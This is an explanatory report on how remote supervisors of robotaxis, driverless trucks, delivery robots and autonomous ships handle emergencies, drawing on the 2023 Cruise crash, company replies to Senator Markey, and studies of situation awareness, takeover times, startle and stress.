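# Human overreaction and poor decisions by remote supervisors of autonomous systems in emergencies

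## What remote supervisors do and how their interventions can go wrong

Remote supervisors watch, advise or take control of autonomous systems from a distance. Operators of robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots, drones and a few ships rely on them because the software still cannot handle every situation alone. Most of the work is routine, such as approving a way round a double-parked van for a car that has stopped behind it. Occasionally an alert concerns an emergency, and the supervisor has little time, a partial view and no physical feel of the vehicle. Supervisors may then act too late or choose the wrong action. They may also overreact, which means intervening unnecessarily or more drastically than the situation requires.

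### A crash seen from Arizona

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan struck a woman crossing the street at Fifth and Market in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) reported that a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The car was moving at 7 mph as it dragged her, according to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023).

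Within seconds of the impact, Cruise's control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, received an alert with three seconds of video. Hourly staff there watched the fleet from cubicles with three screens each. According to interview notes from the later investigation, quoted by The Autopian, one assistant saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side."

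The people in Scottsdale never got to decide whether the car could safely move. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the car sent its crash alert but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. Koopman suggests in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that if the car had waited, and an assistant had missed the signs of a person underneath and approved the move, few people would consider that assistant blameless.

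The crash is one of the few real emergencies that the public record describes from the supervisors' side. The record shows what they could see and how little time they had, but we can only guess how well they would have chosen.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies and his office's subsequent report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), describe the work in unusual detail, though mostly in the companies' own words.

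Remote monitoring means watching one or more systems and deciding whether any needs help. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study by the US research organisation MITRE, describes it as largely one-way, with vehicles sending data to dashboards and maps. A person who only monitors cannot change what a vehicle does, but can report a problem to someone who can intervene.

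Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a system that keeps control of its own motion. The assistant cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Rudin and colleagues sort the exchanges into three types:

- Approval: the vehicle's software proposes one or more options, such as a route round a parked van, and the assistant confirms or picks one.
- Input: the assistant supplies the answer, for instance by drawing the route or identifying an object in the road.
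- Request: the assistant starts the exchange, for instance by telling a vehicle to stop or by closing off an area to the fleet.

Approval and input begin with a prompt from the vehicle, whereas a request begins when a person judges that something is wrong. Requests therefore leave the most room for unnecessary intervention. In all three types, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive the vehicle) still has to work out how to carry out the advice, and the companies maintain that it will reject unsafe advice.

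Centres also differ in how they match people to vehicles. Some assign each assistant a fixed set of vehicles to follow all shift. Others put alerts in a queue, and the next free assistant takes the next one. Waymo works this way, and its agents do not watch vehicles continuously. An assistant who takes an alert from a queue has not seen what happened in the minutes before it.

Remote driving means controlling a vehicle's steering, speed and braking from a distance. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told the senator that its staff may do this on the road. Tesla described it as a last resort. The remote driver can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software caps the speed at 10 mph. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and a remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (Electrek, 2026). In January 2026, another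 remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third crash with a remote driver followed in Houston. The first two cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The first two crashes began as requests for help with a car that was stuck or needed directions, so they show remote drivers failing at low speed on a routine job, but not how often the same people would fail in an emergency.

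Remote assistance is harder to separate from remote driving than the definitions suggest. Waymo, which does not use remote driving, has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training. Koopman objects to the distinction more broadly, because assistants may have to judge whether a shape in the road is a person, what a police officer's gesture means, or whether a car may enter the oncoming lane. Koopman's test is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, largely regardless of whether that person has a steering wheel.

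All three roles exist outside robotaxis. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's assistants support driverless trucks but cannot drive them. Pavement delivery robots rely more on people. According to a company description reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for robot navigation, the robots handle an estimated 80% or more of their surroundings autonomously, and remote staff help at junctions and blocked paths. Crews have flown drones remotely for decades, and police and fire services now send drones ahead of officers. Shipping companies have begun to watch, and sometimes steer, vessels from control rooms on shore.

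### From alert to action

Rudin and colleagues break an intervention into steps. The vehicle detects a problem, raises an alert and starts sending details of the scene. The assistant and the vehicle then act to reduce the risk, and someone tells the passenger what is going on.

Before acting on an alert, the supervisor has to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor may perceive a pedestrian near a car but not understand that she is under it, and so fail to predict what will happen when the car moves.

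Lead time is the time between an alert to the supervisor and the moment by which an action must take effect. Within that time, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and choose an action, and the vehicle has to respond. Latency, the delay in the link between vehicle and supervisor, also uses up lead time, because the supervisor sees a slightly old picture and the command takes time to reach the vehicle. If all of this takes longer than the lead time, even a perfect decision takes effect too late.

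Engineers can relieve this pressure by building vehicles that reach a minimal risk condition by themselves when they cannot continue. This is a stable state, usually a stop. Aurora told the senator that if no assistant answers, its truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Once the truck is parked, the assistant's decision is no longer urgent. But a stopped vehicle can still block a fire engine or sit in fast traffic, and in San Francisco the attempt to reach the roadside caused part of the harm.

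A remote supervisor may also count as a safety layer, one of several independent means of preventing a hazard from causing harm. But it is hard to make the supervisor independent of the vehicle. A supervisor who sees the street only through the vehicle's cameras shares many of its blind spots, and one asked to approve the software's proposal starts from the software's interpretation of the scene.

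### Four kinds of failure

An intervention is unneeded if the system would have coped without it. Suppose a robotaxi is already slowing safely for a cyclist when a supervisor, alarmed by the video, orders it to stop abruptly. The stop endangers a motorcyclist behind the car.

An excessive intervention responds to a real need but does more than the situation requires. For example, a supervisor might order a truck to stop completely for debris on a motorway when slowing down and changing lanes would have been enough. A remote driver might turn the wheel too far when correcting a small drift. Rudin and colleagues warn that stopping suddenly at speed is dangerous, and they propose a "soft stop", in which the vehicle slows while the assistant works out what is happening.

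An intervention can be wrong even when it is timely and moderate. Koopman writes that in January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

The remaining failure is intervening late or not at all. The Cruise crash is an example, although the staff in Scottsdale could hardly have done better, since the car had started moving before they could reply.

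Only unneeded or excessive interventions count as overreaction. Distinguishing them from other failures matters because reducing one kind of failure can increase another. A company that trains its staff to act faster will probably see fewer late interventions but more unneeded ones. Giving staff more time to look has the opposite effect. Neither change helps much when a remote assistant has misread a traffic light.

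Real events are hard to sort into these classes. To call an intervention unneeded, an investigator has to establish what the vehicle would have done without it, usually by replaying the vehicle's recorded data in a simulation. Tesla's crash into the fence could have been an excessive input, with too much speed and steering, or a wrong one, if the remote driver misjudged where the kerb was. The published account describes the car's movements but not what the driver could see.

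### Who does the work, and how often

The replies to Markey establish where remote assistants sit and which licences they hold.

| Company | Location of assistants | Driver's licence | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for physical disability | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | No |
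| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Philippine licence for staff there | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | US | No |

Aurora, May Mobility and Tesla employ their assistants directly. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where it oversees them both directly and through outside vendors. Markey's office objected that a foreign licence does not replace an American driving test. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local road rules and that a senior team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. A licence is weak evidence of skill at this job, since no driving test covers reading an unfamiliar street from a few camera views.

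Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That ratio is workable only if few vehicles need help at once. Public information doesn't show how many do, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate without knowing the total number of interventions of the same kind. Tesla's three crashes involving a remote driver are only some of the interventions that went wrong, and the public record doesn't show how many times its staff had taken control by then. If they had done so 300 times, one takeover in 100 ended in a crash, but if they had done so 30,000 times, the figure is one in 10,000.

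Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, but mileage does not show how often a person had to decide something. Dividing agents' mistakes by the number of requests would understate their error rate, because Waymo says its software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, a more useful figure, but did not get it. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

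May Mobility defended withholding the figures by arguing that they are not comparable between firms and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets that would expose its engineering progress, and added that the raw number of requests is not material to the performance of its driving system. That claim about the software is arguable, but it does not help anyone judge the remote supervisors. Fear of competitors is a reason to keep the figures out of a published letter, but a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator. A bill that Markey introduced in January 2026 would require companies to report miles travelled and unplanned stoppages, according to the senator's office (2026). Stoppages would be more relevant, though they would still leave out what the remote supervisor did. Emergencies would need a separate count, because thousands of correct answers about parked vans are little evidence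 of how well a supervisor would handle the one alert that involves a pedestrian.

The companies also reply, more broadly, that none of this has much effect on safety. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to the senator that requests for assistance are not meant to help a car avoid a collision in real time. Zoox took the same position. If they are right, a slow or foolish answer delays a passenger by some minutes. But Rudin and colleagues found the boundary between safety-critical and other work in these centres poorly defined, and they recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. Commercial plans are becoming less cautious, and under some of them one person would supervise more than 30 vehicles. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell, Medojevic and colleagues (2026) say these plans rest on the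 optimistic premise that a remote operator can easily replace a standby driver on board.

In a 2026 letter to the federal road safety regulator, Markey called remote assistants an "important redundancy mechanism" that can also bring new risks. The value of that redundancy depends on cases in which the other safety layers have already failed, when a person's emergency response may be the main thing preventing a fault from causing an injury.

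## How long it takes to understand a scene through a screen

A remote supervisor who receives an alert knows that a vehicle has a problem, but often not what the problem is. Finding out takes several steps, and each of them uses up lead time.

### From noticing to predicting

The supervisor first has to notice the alert. Someone watching a quiet dashboard may notice it within a second, but someone busy with another vehicle has to finish that job or drop it.

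The supervisor next has to find the right vehicle and the right view. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022, doctoral thesis, Royal Holloway, University of London) describes workstations that spread the video over up to six screens. The supervisor may have to switch between cameras by hand to look around, and has to work out where the vehicle is, which way it faces and where it was headed.

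To build situation awareness, a supervisor has to perceive what is in the scene, understand it, and predict what will happen next. Suppose a lorry is standing in the lane ahead with its hazard lights on. A supervisor who sees the lorry but does not understand that it has broken down may order the vehicle to wait behind it for hours. A supervisor who understands this but does not predict that the cars behind will pull out to pass may send the vehicle into the path of one of them.

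These steps overlap, and people do not take them strictly in order. Mutzenich asked ten people to describe videos of driving and found that they mixed understanding with prediction, and that their expectations could influence what they looked for. Adding up a separate time for each step would therefore overstate the total.

The total also depends on how much the alert explains. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, timed the operators of autonomous vehicles in arid and wooded terrain. According to Mutzenich, operators needed about 29 seconds to gain situation awareness when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy. When the vehicle could not give a cause, they needed 162 seconds on average. These times don't apply directly to robotaxis, because the vehicles were off-road machines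 from more than twenty years ago. The more than fivefold difference is more useful, because a vehicle that has failed to recognise a hazard can't identify it in the alert.

### What the screen leaves out

A remote supervisor usually can't feel the braking, bumps and loss of grip that a driver in the seat feels. Depth is also harder to judge on a flat picture, partly because a fixed camera doesn't show nearby objects shifting against distant ones when the supervisor's head moves. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on interfaces for remote driving, lists network delay, a narrow field of view, poor depth perception, disorientation in an unfamiliar place and the work of managing several cameras among the main difficulties.

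Video also loses small details. Mutzenich kept strictly to the speed limit while filming clips for the experiments, and more than once other drivers responded with rude gestures. The gestures were obvious from the driver's seat but invisible in the recordings. A remote supervisor could likewise miss a driver's wave to go ahead or a pedestrian's glance before stepping out.

The evidence on whether sound helps is mixed. Mutzenich watched five people drive a pallet truck round a warehouse by remote control. Their first sign of trouble was usually a noise, such as the screech of a broken pallet dragging along the floor. When the sound failed, they often drove faster, and one said, "I can't hear the damage I am doing". But sound made no difference in an online experiment where 94 people watched driving clips and answered questions about them, possibly because of wind noise on the recordings.

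Extra pictures can distract a supervisor. In the same online experiment, participants answered less accurately when the screen included a rear view. None of the questions concerned anything behind the car, so the rear view could only distract them, though a supervisor who needs to reverse would want it. In the warehouse, a large central picture had a similar effect. Operators said that it drew them in and that they used the other cameras less. One of them kept following the central picture after it had frozen for three or four seconds, and didn't notice that the other cameras showed the truck heading for the racking.

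The most important omission may be the period before the alert. A driver who looks up from a phone still knows roughly what the road, traffic and weather are like. A remote supervisor who takes an alert from a queue knows none of this. A recording can fill part of the gap, as Cruise's three-second clip was meant to do, but the supervisor has to spend time watching it while the scene changes.

Remote supervisors have some advantages over drivers. They may be able to see behind the vehicle without turning round, or use sensors that detect things a driver would miss. These help most when the supervisor has time to consult them.

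### Timed decisions from video

Mutzenich's main timing experiment is close to the routine work of a remote assistant. It used 60 clips filmed from a parked car, showing roadworks, closed gates, dead ends, objects in the road and similar obstacles. Participants imagined that an automated vehicle had stopped there and chose whether it should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse. They watched half the clips on a monitor, dragging the all-round picture with a mouse, and half in a headset, turning their heads to look around. Mutzenich recruited 52 licensed drivers with an average of 26 years' experience, but analysed data from only 47 because of technical faults.

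On the monitor, participants took 5.81 seconds on average to decide, and 92% of their decisions were correct. In the headset, they took 4.65 seconds, and 96% were correct. Both displays used the same all-round video, so searching the scene with a mouse probably accounts for part of the difference of about one second. Decisions took between 2 and 12 seconds, depending on the scene and the display. They took about 25% longer for clips with closed gates than for clips with roadworks. On the monitor, deciding to reverse took about 50% longer than deciding to continue, presumably because participants ruled out the other options first.

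The experimental task was easier than an emergency in several ways. The participants had practised, knew when each clip would begin and had only four answers to choose from. The car was stationary, and they could answer before the manoeuvre was possible because the imagined vehicle would wait until it was safe. The research team had also discarded 22 of the original 90 clips because the correct answer was contentious, whereas real alerts would include such cases.

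On the other hand, the participants were not professionals, and they became slightly faster during the study. Trained staff might well take less than six seconds on scenes like these. Six seconds is best read as the time an experienced driver needs to understand a simple, stationary scene through a monitor, though about one decision in twelve was still wrong.

In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) had 47 participants take over remote driving tasks in simulated city traffic. Reisinger varied the lead time, the complexity of the scene and whether the video included added information from the vehicle's sensors. Extra lead time helped most in complex scenes. Complexity made every measure worse, while the added sensor information improved performance.

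The public summary of the thesis gives the direction of these effects but no threshold in seconds. The effects are still a reason not to set one lead time for all alerts. Software is more likely to need help in complicated scenes, which also take people longest to understand. If designers test a lead time on an empty street, it may therefore be too short at the junction where the vehicle calls for help.

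### Readiness after a long watch

Supervisors who follow the same vehicles throughout a shift should start with an advantage, because they may have seen what led up to the alert. But they have to stay attentive while very little happens. According to *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, people's minds drift from the task when they supervise a system without constantly interacting with it. The paper cites estimates that taking over a ship safely requires around 20 seconds or more, even for someone already in the control room.

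Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested this with 32 people, some gamers and some navigators. Each participant watched one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes before a critical event, then had 20 or 60 seconds to act. Everyone dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the second the participant had to spot the problem and take over.

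The length of the watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Participants did worse when they had 20 seconds rather than 60, when they supervised three ships rather than one, and when they had no decision-support system. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

The weak effect of boredom is somewhat surprising, and it suggests that half an hour of watching doesn't necessarily make a supervisor useless. But half an hour is a small part of a working shift. Participants in an experiment also have good reason to expect that something will happen, whereas a supervisor on a night shift may have gone weeks without an emergency. We can't infer from this result how that supervisor would respond in the seventh hour.

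People supervising ships did worse with a 20-second window than with a minute, even though ships move and turn slowly. A road emergency rarely allows as much as 20 seconds.

Readiness can also decline over months. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects operators who seldom intervene to lose their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel behaves. Mutzenich saw a small example in the warehouse, where a trained operator who had been on leave for some months made time-consuming errors. Better automation will make this decline harder to avoid, since it leaves supervisors fewer real interventions to learn from.

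Assigning alerts through a queue spares assistants the boredom of continuous watching, and frequent routine requests keep them in practice with the controls, but they face an unfamiliar scene at the start of every alert. Nobody appears to have compared queued alerts with continuous watching in a realistic emergency, so it's unclear which leaves the supervisor better prepared.

### What happens with drivers on board

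Researchers have studied people taking over from automation inside a car far more often than they have studied remote supervisors. In these experiments, the car drives itself while the person reads, plays a game or looks at a tablet, until they have to take control.

One simulator experiment with 27 participants closely resembled an emergency. The automation failed without warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the car reached a hazard. Few of those given 2 seconds got past the hazard safely, but most of those given 5 or 8 seconds did. They were already behind the wheel with the road in front of them. A remote driver with the same 5 seconds would still have to open the video and find the hazard in it.

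Estimates for a proper understanding are longer. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for drivers, summarises earlier findings that people need 7 to 12 seconds to gain situation awareness after a request to take over, and up to 20 seconds to judge the relative speeds of surrounding vehicles. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report published by the British government, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for response times. Tasks that require a higher level of understanding take longer than basic perception.

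The type of task explains some of this spread. In a laboratory experiment, 34 people watched traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds and then rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a diagram. They judged the number of cars better after longer clips. Tan and Zhang gave 31 people 12 different lead times, from 6 to 60 seconds, before a motorway exit, and found better situation awareness with lead times of 16 seconds or more. But an exit is a planned event, and designers of an emergency response would not count on a minute's notice.

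Individual differences are also large. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, report that takeovers without an immediate hazard typically take 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A system that depends on the supervisor acting in time should allow enough time for nearly everyone to succeed, because slower people would regularly miss a deadline based on the average.

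For a remote supervisor who hasn't been watching, the in-car times are more likely to be too short than too long. People on board don't have to find the vehicle and the camera, and they have sound, motion and side vision from the start. Some evidence suggests the times could instead be too long. Participants absorbed in a game may react more slowly than a professional who is paid to wait for alerts, and drivers have reacted faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster again after several rides. Only a direct comparison could show the size of the difference.

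### Quick responses and poor ones

A short takeover time can reflect a short lead time rather than good performance. According to the meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each additional second of lead time lengthens the takeover by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so people keep most of the extra time in reserve. This relationship may disappear at very short lead times, possibly because people respond by reflex.

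Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how drivers who were busy with a tablet took back control in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The car prompted them to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could regain control in a couple of seconds in both cases, but with 5 seconds they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. A driver who brakes without checking the mirrors doesn't know whether a lorry is close behind, even though braking may be the right response to the obstacle.

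Steering can suffer in the same way. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) reviews studies that distinguish a driver's first input from the quality of the driving that follows, and concludes that fast responses can come with poorer control of steering or speed. Drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a high level of automation and as many as 40 to stabilise the car completely, and they are already driving for much of that time.

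A person may take control before fully understanding the scene. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites evidence from eye movements that drivers need more time after taking over to perceive all the relevant objects. It also notes that earlier recommendations of 3 to 5 seconds came from expert drivers who were simply waiting to take over. Those conditions are about as favourable as possible, and a supervisor responding to an unexpected alert is unlikely to have them.

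Remote assistants who don't steer the vehicle can also act before they understand the scene. An assistant might approve a vehicle's proposed route in two seconds, after seeing that the lane is clear but missing a cyclist approaching from the side. The company's records would show an excellent response time, but to judge whether the assistant had understood the scene, the company would need to check the decision against everything that was visible at the time. Even calm participants in a simulator act before they have seen everything relevant, and startle and stress add to the problem.

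### Which emergencies leave enough time

A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres every second. It would cover 78 metres in the 5.81 seconds that Mutzenich's participants needed to understand a scene on the monitor, and 62 metres in the time needed with a headset. If a scene took 12 seconds to understand, the car would travel 161 metres.

The car then needs another 14 metres to stop from 30 mph, with firm braking of 6.5 metres per second squared. The alert would have to come when the hazard is at least 92 metres away for a supervisor who takes the average time to decide on the monitor to prevent a collision. This assumes that the supervisor notices the alert at once, the link has no delay and the car brakes immediately.

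Reversing the calculation gives the time left before the car must start to brake. If a hazard is *d* metres ahead, the car's speed is *v* and its braking deceleration is *a*, this time is (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*. The table shows it for some illustrative hazards at 30 mph.

| Hazard | Distance when the alert is sent | Time left before braking must begin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 20 m | 0.5 seconds |
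| Pedestrian enters the road 3 seconds ahead | 40 m | 2 seconds |
| Car reverses out of a driveway | 80 m | 4.9 seconds |
| Broken-down lorry on a straight road | 200 m | 13.9 seconds |

The 3-second case matches the warning that Levendovics and colleagues gave drivers in their emergency experiment, where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a vending machine. Three seconds is about a third of the average decision time on a monitor. An average supervisor would come closer to deciding in time with the reversing car, but would still be almost a second late. Only the lorry leaves enough time for an average decision, and a supervisor who needed 12 seconds would have less than two seconds to spare.

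The warning distance needed increases with speed. At 65 mph, a car travels 169 metres in 5.81 seconds and needs another 65 metres to stop with the same braking, so the alert would have to come 234 metres before the hazard. A loaded truck would generally need more distance.

A remote supervisor can't rescue a vehicle from hazards that leave only a few seconds to react, such as a pedestrian stepping out, a car cutting in or a vehicle ahead braking suddenly. In these cases the vehicle has to brake or steer by itself. Better training or a faster network would not change this, because the supervisor would have too little time to understand the scene even with no delay.

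When a supervisor has about 10 to 20 seconds, the outcome depends on the scene and the action required. A supervisor who sees a blocked lane well ahead could probably confirm that the vehicle should slow down. Choosing a gap in moving traffic is much less realistic, since people may need 20 seconds just to judge relative speeds. A supervisor already watching the vehicle would have a better chance than one who took the alert from a queue, but neither would have much time to look again.

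Remote help is more plausible when the vehicle has stopped and can safely stay where it is. In the Cruise crash, the staff in Arizona would have had time to examine the scene if the car had stayed still after the impact.

Some emergencies on the water also last long enough for a remote operator to contribute. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged a sequence of a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and the loss of the link to shore on an uncrewed river ferry. The passengers and remote operator were simulated, but the rescue services were professional. The exercise exposed problems with coordination, communication, situation awareness and physical access. An operator on shore may have several minutes to understand a fire, but still depends on the passengers or a rescue crew to put it out.

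## What sudden stress does to attention and choice

An alert about an injured pedestrian may shock a remote supervisor on an otherwise ordinary shift. Psychologists distinguish startle, surprise and acute stress. These reactions have different triggers and durations, so results for one may not apply to the others.

### Startle, surprise and acute stress

Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflex that typically begins within a tenth of a second. People blink, raise their shoulders, bend their elbows and curl their fingers. If the threat persists, the heart speeds up and breathing quickens. Attention goes to the threat, leaving less for everything else.

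Surprise is the reaction to an event that contradicts what a person expected, even if the event isn't loud or frightening. If the map shows a vehicle as parked while its video shows the street moving past, the supervisor will be surprised but probably won't flinch. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, call the next step reframing, in which the person has to drop one explanation of the situation and find another before choosing what to do. Reframing takes effort and relies on working memory, the small store of facts a person can keep in mind at once, which stress easily disrupts.

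Acute stress lasts longer and has a fast and a slow part. According to *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, the fast part is arousal, which researchers can measure almost immediately in the heart rate, pupils and skin. The slow part is the hormone cortisol, which typically peaks 30 to 60 minutes after the stressful event. An emergency on the road will usually be over before cortisol peaks, but a fire on a ferry may not be.

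One alert could set off all of these reactions. Suppose an alarm and a flashing message alert a supervisor that a delivery robot has hit something. The startled supervisor keeps looking at the message while another camera shows a child approaching the robot. Psychologists call this fixation. The supervisor first guesses that the robot has clipped a bin, because earlier alerts of this kind involved bins, and may keep believing this despite evidence against it.

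If the situation then stops making sense, the supervisor may do nothing for several seconds. They could be thinking hard during that time, though an observer might call it freezing. They may instead fall back on the most practised response, such as telling the robot to carry on, or choose a drastic one, such as halting every robot in the district. The experimental evidence is stronger for delays and botched procedures than for drastic actions.

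### Surprised pilots in a simulator

Landman and colleagues tested 20 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, in a moving simulator. The pilots had to recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, by pushing the nose down. After a briefing, they practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls.

Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. In one test, the researchers told the pilot when to expect it. In the other, they pretended that the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, then started the stall while the pilot was looking away from the instruments to answer a question about sickness. The order of the two tests varied among pilots.

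The team scored four parts of the recovery procedure. The effect size in the table is Cohen's *d*, where 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
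| Push down promptly and avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised, and nobody met more. The first response took an average of 4.1 seconds in the surprise stall and 2.0 seconds in the announced one. Some of the extra delay probably came from pilots looking away rather than from surprise, and the experiment can't separate the two. Remote supervisors will often be looking at something else when an alert arrives, so the combined delay is still relevant to them.

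The pilots were surprised but not very frightened. On scales from 0 to 10, their average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4, while their average anxiety rating rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, an increase that was not statistically significant. One pilot reported a different "mental image" of the coming task and "had to switch". Working in a safe office would give a supervisor some protection against errors caused by fear, but a mistaken expectation can form just as easily there.

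All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Several had missed parts of the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that full proficiency might protect pilots against surprise.

Chen and colleagues found more evidence of harm from startle than from surprise. In their experiment, 26 professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light aircraft. The scenarios included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank display, a false stall alarm and two uneventful flights. During each flight, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked once if it was odd or twice if it was even. Slower answers suggested that the pilot had less attention to spare.

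Afterwards the pilots rated how startled and surprised they had been, on scales from 1 to 5. Each extra point of startle was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower, a standardised effect of 0.36. Surprise had no separate effect on speed, and neither reaction had a significant effect on accuracy.

Even a pilot who moved from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would therefore answer only about a fifth of a second later. That delay is small compared with the several seconds people need to understand a street scene on a monitor. The type of event mattered more. After the engine failure, pilots answered 0.46 seconds more slowly than at rest on the runway, and their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. After the lightning strike, the most startling event, they answered only 0.12 seconds more slowly, and their speed soon recovered.

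The lightning required no action, whereas the engine failure required the pilot to control an aircraft that was rolling and turning to one side. In the scenarios that required manual corrections, the slowing lasted for all 28 seconds measured. For a remote driver, the work after an alarm may take up more attention than the jolt itself.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Landman's team scored a procedure that pilots had to recall from memory, while Chen's team measured a side task that pilots were told to treat as secondary. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been so easy to explain that pilots did not need to do much reframing. They cite a laboratory study in which startle did not impair performance and slightly improved it under a heavy mental load.

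In Chen's experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed less (a correlation of −0.60). Older pilots also slowed less, and age and flying hours were so closely related that the result can't show which mattered. Even if experience was the cause, the finding may not apply to remote supervisors, because handling thousands of alerts about parked vans is different preparation from thousands of hours of flying.

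### Decisions under stress

*Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* (Van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies of acute stress and its chemistry. Moderate amounts of noradrenaline and dopamine support working memory, but very low or very high amounts impair it. Under strong stress, activity falls in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning, and rises in regions involved in emotion and habit. People then tend to act out of habit rather than deliberate.

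Relying on habit under stress can be harmful, depending on the habit. A remote assistant who has approved hundreds of proposed routes may approve one more without checking for a person under the car, but one with a well-practised habit of holding the vehicle still could make the safer choice without much thought.

Only 18 of the 44 studies involved people; 24 used animals, mostly rats, and two used computer models. The studies were too varied for van Herk and colleagues to calculate an average effect. Their review does cite some studies closer to remote supervision. In one laboratory study, military personnel under moderate stress more often mistook friends for enemies and wrongly pulled the trigger. In another, police communicators made more errors on a complex mental task after a highly stressful event. Communicators deal with emergencies from a distance, so they are a better comparison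 for remote supervisors than soldiers are.

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested how acute stress affects people's performance on problems with a correct answer. The 42 participants, mostly students, each made two laboratory visits. On one visit, they gave a speech for an imaginary job and counted down from 2,047 in steps of 17 in front of two observers. On the other, they gave an easier speech and did easier arithmetic without the observers.

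After each of these exercises, participants attempted 72 puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight items with different values and weights, and participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Higher cortisol was associated with poorer decisions and with more puzzles on which participants felt short of time. Performance fell most when stress and time pressure coincided, although this pattern came from an unplanned analysis.

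Cortisol was high during the hour or so that participants spent on the puzzles, so the result applies more to the rest of a supervisor's shift than to the first ten seconds of an emergency. A supervisor who has just handled a collision may choose badly on the next alert, even if it is routine.

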